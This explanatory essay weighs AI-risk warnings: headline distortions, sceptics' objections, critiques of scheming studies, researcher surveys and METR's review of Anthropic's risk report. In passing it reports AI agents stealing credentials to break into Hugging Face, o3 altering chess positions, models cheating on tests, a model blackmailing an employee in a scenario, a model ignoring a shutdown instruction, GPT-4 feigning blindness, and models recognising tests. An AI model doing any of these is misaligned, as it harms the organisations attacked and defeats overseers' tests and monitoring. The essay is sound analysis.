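### How a worry became a headline

Amodei's sentence about the swarm spread worldwide within days. The table compares its wording with NDTV's headline, *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*.

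| Amodei's essay | NDTV's headline |
|---|---|
| "Given the accelerating rate of AI capability development" | Left out |
| "it's my worry that" | "Anthropic CEO Warns" |
| "in 6–12 months" | "In 6 To 12 Months" |
| "such a swarm" | "AI Swarm" |
| "could be capable of taking over" | "Could Take Over" |
| "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" | "Internet" |

The most important change is that the headline drops the word "such". In the essay, the word refers to an imagined swarm that is as misaligned as OpenAI's agents were in July but more capable. Amodei says what such a swarm could do, but not how likely one is to exist. The headline can easily be read as a forecast that a takeover might happen by a certain date. NDTV also put its shortened version in quotation marks, as if Amodei had written it, although the article itself quotes his sentence accurately.

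Other outlets changed different parts of the warning. One version of the Tom's Guide headline stated the worry as fact ("we're 6–12 months away from AI swarming the internet"), while the headline on the article itself uses "could be". *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave only the near end of the range in its summary, "as soon as six months from now". The Korea Times wrote that a swarm might be able to take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. In the essay, that condition applies to how much worse the damage would get afterwards.

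The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) gave the closest paraphrase, keeping the words "could be capable". Three days after the essay appeared, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that security experts doubted the scenario was feasible.

Small changes in wording can also alter a risk estimate. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* introduced this as a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", just before quoting him. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the paraphrase more than doubled the risk for that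 period.

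## How strong are the objections, and how can a warning be tested?

Some critics doubt that skill in a test would give an AI system much influence over the world. Others question the headlines, the experiments, the motives of the people giving the warnings, or whether anyone could ever show such a warning to be wrong.

### Does capability bring power?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI may change society as much as electricity or the internet did, but gradually and under human control. They reject treating AI as a "separate species", a phrase close to the one Christiano used in his lectures.

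Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning how much it can change its surroundings. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capability brings power. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, so they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. A model might design an excellent drug, for example, but somebody would still have to make it, test it on volunteers and get a regulator's approval.

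People also need time to put an invention to use. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, points to a big gap between models and products. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product that programmers have to adopt and fit into their work. A benchmark score for the model doesn't show whether the product is useful.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. dkalish adds that the profit motive and rivalry between the United States and China will push people to remove whatever slows AI's spread.

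The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to trust AI with important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. But OpenAI's agents were still in a test, and they stole credentials to gain access outside it that nobody had decided to give them. On the other hand, Hugging Face shut them out within about two days, and the ordinary precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor favor, such as monitoring and restricted access, would probably have stopped them sooner.

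Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By autumn 2026, AI had matched superforecasters on one set of questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had talked quiz takers into wrong answers that cost them money more often than paid human persuaders had. But those persuaders weren't trained. AI later beat champion debaters, but they were arguing about public policy, not trying to get people to act against their own interests. The prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025, but these experiments don't quite test it.

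### What ape language research got wrong

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, which an animal can produce without any grammar by making signs almost at random until food arrives.

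In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating these mistakes. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, so they have no obvious reason to dismiss the danger, and they say they want better experiments because they take it seriously.

Critics first object to the use of anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

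Many studies also lacked a control condition, a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. Suppose a model told to finish its math problems ignores a shutdown instruction in seven runs out of 100, which sounds like a wish to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless story, in which the model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it also sticks with the first dessert in seven runs out of 100, it is probably just inconsistent when instructions conflict. If it never does, the shutdown result needs an explanation other than inconsistency.

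The other complaints from Summerfield's team are about theory and wording. In one scenario, a model could reach its goal by blackmailing an employee about an affair, but the scenario's designers acknowledged that they had closed off other routes and put the model under strong pressure. The team compares this to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't show how the actor behaves at home. The chess study in which agents altered the board also counted some moves as hacking merely because they were unexpected, although an unexpected move may just be a bad one. The team accepts that the finding holds for o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games.

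One reply is that a single example is enough when the worst case is terrible. Summerfield's team responds with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. Whether the player cheated or made a mistake matters for the next match, and only repeated observation can settle it. Another reply is that capability is dangerous whatever a model tends to do. The team agrees but considers this a lesser danger, because you can tell a fully compliant model what to do. However, some models in ImpossibleBench often cheated even under the strictest instructions, which weakens that answer.

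Later research has met many of these demands. Vaid compared agents that saw a teammate cheat with agents that saw honest work. Anthropic replayed one of its incidents with the evidence changed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports its four incidents alongside the number of transcripts searched, 481 million. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. An incident rate like this is much more useful than a striking transcript, although an earlier AI search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access.

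The objection is strongest against claims about what a model wants. OpenAI at first misread why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though it had their written reasoning. But Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers regardless of what the agents wanted. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but warns that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Motives matter more for predicting what a stronger model would do next than for assessing the damage already done.

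### Can a brittle system be a dangerous opponent?

Melanie Mitchell has long argued that AI systems perform extremely well until they fail, often without warning. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes work by researchers at Apple, who found that adding irrelevant details to simple math problems made several models do dramatically worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct total is 190, because the small kiwis still count.

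High scores can also come from something other than the ability being tested. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, so it had probably seen the earlier problems. A 2018 study described a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include a ruler. Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design controls for such errors, and The Yale Review complains that AI researchers have generally not adopted their methods.

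Memorized answers can't explain the strongest results of 2026. No training text contained a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, because nobody had found one. The best models have also become more reliable at easy questions, although *Humanity's First Exam* shows that they still fail some.

Brittleness protects people only when one mistake is enough to stop the AI. Suppose an agent has an independent 5% chance of breaking into a server on each attempt. It will probably fail on the first try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Brittleness helps most when someone is monitoring the attempts, because defenders who notice the early failures can block the rest.

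Safeguards can be brittle too. Mitchell asks how a system trained extensively to refuse dangerous requests can be so easy to fool with a cleverly worded prompt. If training carries over poorly to unfamiliar situations, a model's good behavior may fail as unexpectedly as its arithmetic does.

### Who gains from sounding dangerous?

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful. It may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes another suspicion, that AI companies want to slow down because they have spent enormous sums on a race nobody can win.

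But companies also gain from sounding safe. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it later walked this back. A company that wanted to advertise how dangerous its models were would be unlikely to blame a configuration error.

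Anthropic's investor prospectus warns that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). This is weak evidence of what the company believes, because companies selling shares in the United States have to disclose serious risks and may be sued if they leave one out.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of whether its leaders believe their warnings. In a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Zvi reprints, Amodei listed steps that had cost Anthropic money. The company had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Its filters on biological questions are so strict that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Calvin had listed steps in the opposite direction, including deals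 for $500 billion worth of computing power and the end of Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. The costly steps suggest that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings, but the warnings could still be wrong.

Some warnings come from former employees of AI companies. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Amodei's September essay appeared days after two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Jacob Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". But Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* notes that Robinson is not especially worried about extinction,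 so his resignation supports a warning about carelessness more than one about an AI takeover.

A warning is good evidence if the speaker would probably have kept quiet if the danger were not real. Suppose a chief executive would give a warning 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Hearing it raises the odds that it is true by only a third. If a particular employee would resign in protest 10% of the time if the warning were true and 1% of the time if it were false, the resignation raises the odds tenfold. But in a company with thousands of employees, a few would probably resign even if the warning were false, so the number of resignations matters more than any single one.

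### What AI researchers think

Surveys also reach researchers who have not chosen to speak out. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad, depending on how the question was worded.

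The wording mattered a lot. The median rose to 10% when the question asked only about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control AI, even though this can't be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

Only about 15% of the people contacted took part. If 40% of them gave a chance of at least 10%, that is 6% of everyone contacted. The views of the other 85% are unknown, so the true share could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%. The uncertainty is much smaller unless worried researchers were far more or far less willing to reply than others. The survey also took place almost three years before the attack on Hugging Face.

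In a smaller study from the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, discussed each other's arguments at length. Afterward, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which the skeptics also saw a substantial chance of a very bad outcome. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly the world can change, which is also the main issue between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics.

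### What warnings do to the public

Critics sometimes say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic threat, its present harms (such as discrimination and misinformation), or its benefits. DIZH, a digital research program run by Zurich's universities, reports that concern about current problems remained high even after participants read dramatic warnings.

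This is good evidence that people can worry about both at once. But the experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read headlines, and a parliament with time for one AI bill may still have to choose. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as concluding that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

Warnings may also fail to move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They reviewed the evidence and ran their own message tests, and found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners might therefore focus on these nearer harms, but a more effective message is not evidence that the danger it describes is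 greater.

### Could anything prove the warnings wrong?

No result seems to count against the claim that AI is unpredictably dangerous. A disaster caused by AI would seem to confirm it, and if nothing happens, the people who made the claim can say that the danger is still to come or that their warnings prevented it.

A warning that gives a probability is still hard to test. In September 2026, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. If that happens, there may be nobody left to check the forecast. Suppose a skeptic says 0.1%, and you think each figure is equally likely to be right. If September 2029 arrives without a catastrophe, your confidence in Christiano's figure should fall only from 50% to 46%, because Christiano also thought a catastrophe unlikely.

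Earlier and more common events make better tests. If you trust both sides equally, and the worried side gives an event an 80% chance while the skeptics give it 20%, your confidence in the worried side should fall from 50% to 20% if the event doesn't happen. Christiano has described what such an event might look like. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. If agents become far more capable over several years and still do neither, his account will look weaker.

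Reassurances are also hard to test. A claim that AI will spread slowly "in the foreseeable future" sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting and persuasion is useful because it can be tested.

Stephen Casper and his colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center are more exact, defining a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that such an incident would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded model that its developer controls or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Investigators could check that prediction after an attack.

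### How METR checked a claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much work it takes to support even a reassuring conclusion. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document. To support the new rating, Anthropic broke it into eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior in all kinds of situations.

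Anthropic supports the claim about undetected misalignment with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the odds of misalignment start even and each argument cuts them to a third. The probability falls to about 1% if the four arguments are independent, but only to about 25% if they all fail when a model can recognize a test, because together they then provide little more evidence than one argument. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

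Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

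That reassurance depends on what models can't yet do, so it will weaken as they improve. METR's next review gave some idea of how soon this might happen. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

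Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in that version that were missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

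### Six questions to ask of a warning

Anthropic had stated which models it meant, what harm it had considered and why it expected none, so METR's reviewers could agree with its rating while rejecting much of its reasoning. Readers can ask the same questions of a typical warning, such as "frontier AI can outmaneuver humans in unpredictable ways", to see what it leaves out.

| Question | What the sentence leaves open |
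|---|---|
| Which system, and with which safeguards? | It could mean a chatbot on sale to the public or an internal model with its safeguards off |
| Who loses, and at what? | "Humans" could be one hurried reader or a team of security engineers |
| What is unpredictable, and for whom? | It could be the next move, the kind of behavior or the date an ability appears, and the surprise could be the public's or the developer's |
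| How likely is it, and by when? | "Can" is true if something has happened once |
| What would happen without the AI, or with different instructions? | Human hackers also surprise security engineers, and a model may only be doing what somebody told it to do |
| What result would count against it? | None |

A person who believes the sentence could replace it with claims like these, in which the numbers and dates are only examples.

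| Claim | What would prove it false |
|---|---|
| **Next move:** When an agent without safeguards breaks into a practice server, engineers who have studied the server will have listed its route in advance less than half the time, and will do better against human hackers | They list the agent's route at least half the time, or do no better against human hackers |
| **Kind of behavior:** By the end of 2027, a developer will confirm a serious incident of a kind that its assessment before release did not mention | Every serious incident confirmed by then is of a kind that the developer's assessment had mentioned |
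| **Date:** By the end of 2027, an agent on sale to the public, with its usual safeguards on and no instruction to hack, will break into another organization's systems and keep its access for a week after the defenders notice | No such case is public by the end of 2027 |

Testing the first claim takes only an experiment, which a testing institute could run in a few weeks. Testing the second requires independent judges who agree beforehand on what counts as a new kind of incident, since "unauthorized access" could cover almost anything an agent does on a network. Testing the third depends on companies reporting break-ins, so whoever makes that claim should also say how many break-ins they expect to go unreported.

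A security engineer could also accept the first claim, doubt the second and think the third very unlikely, without contradiction. Even if all three turned out to be false, the original sentence would still be true, because OpenAI's agents had already outmaneuvered Hugging Face's defenders in July 2026.
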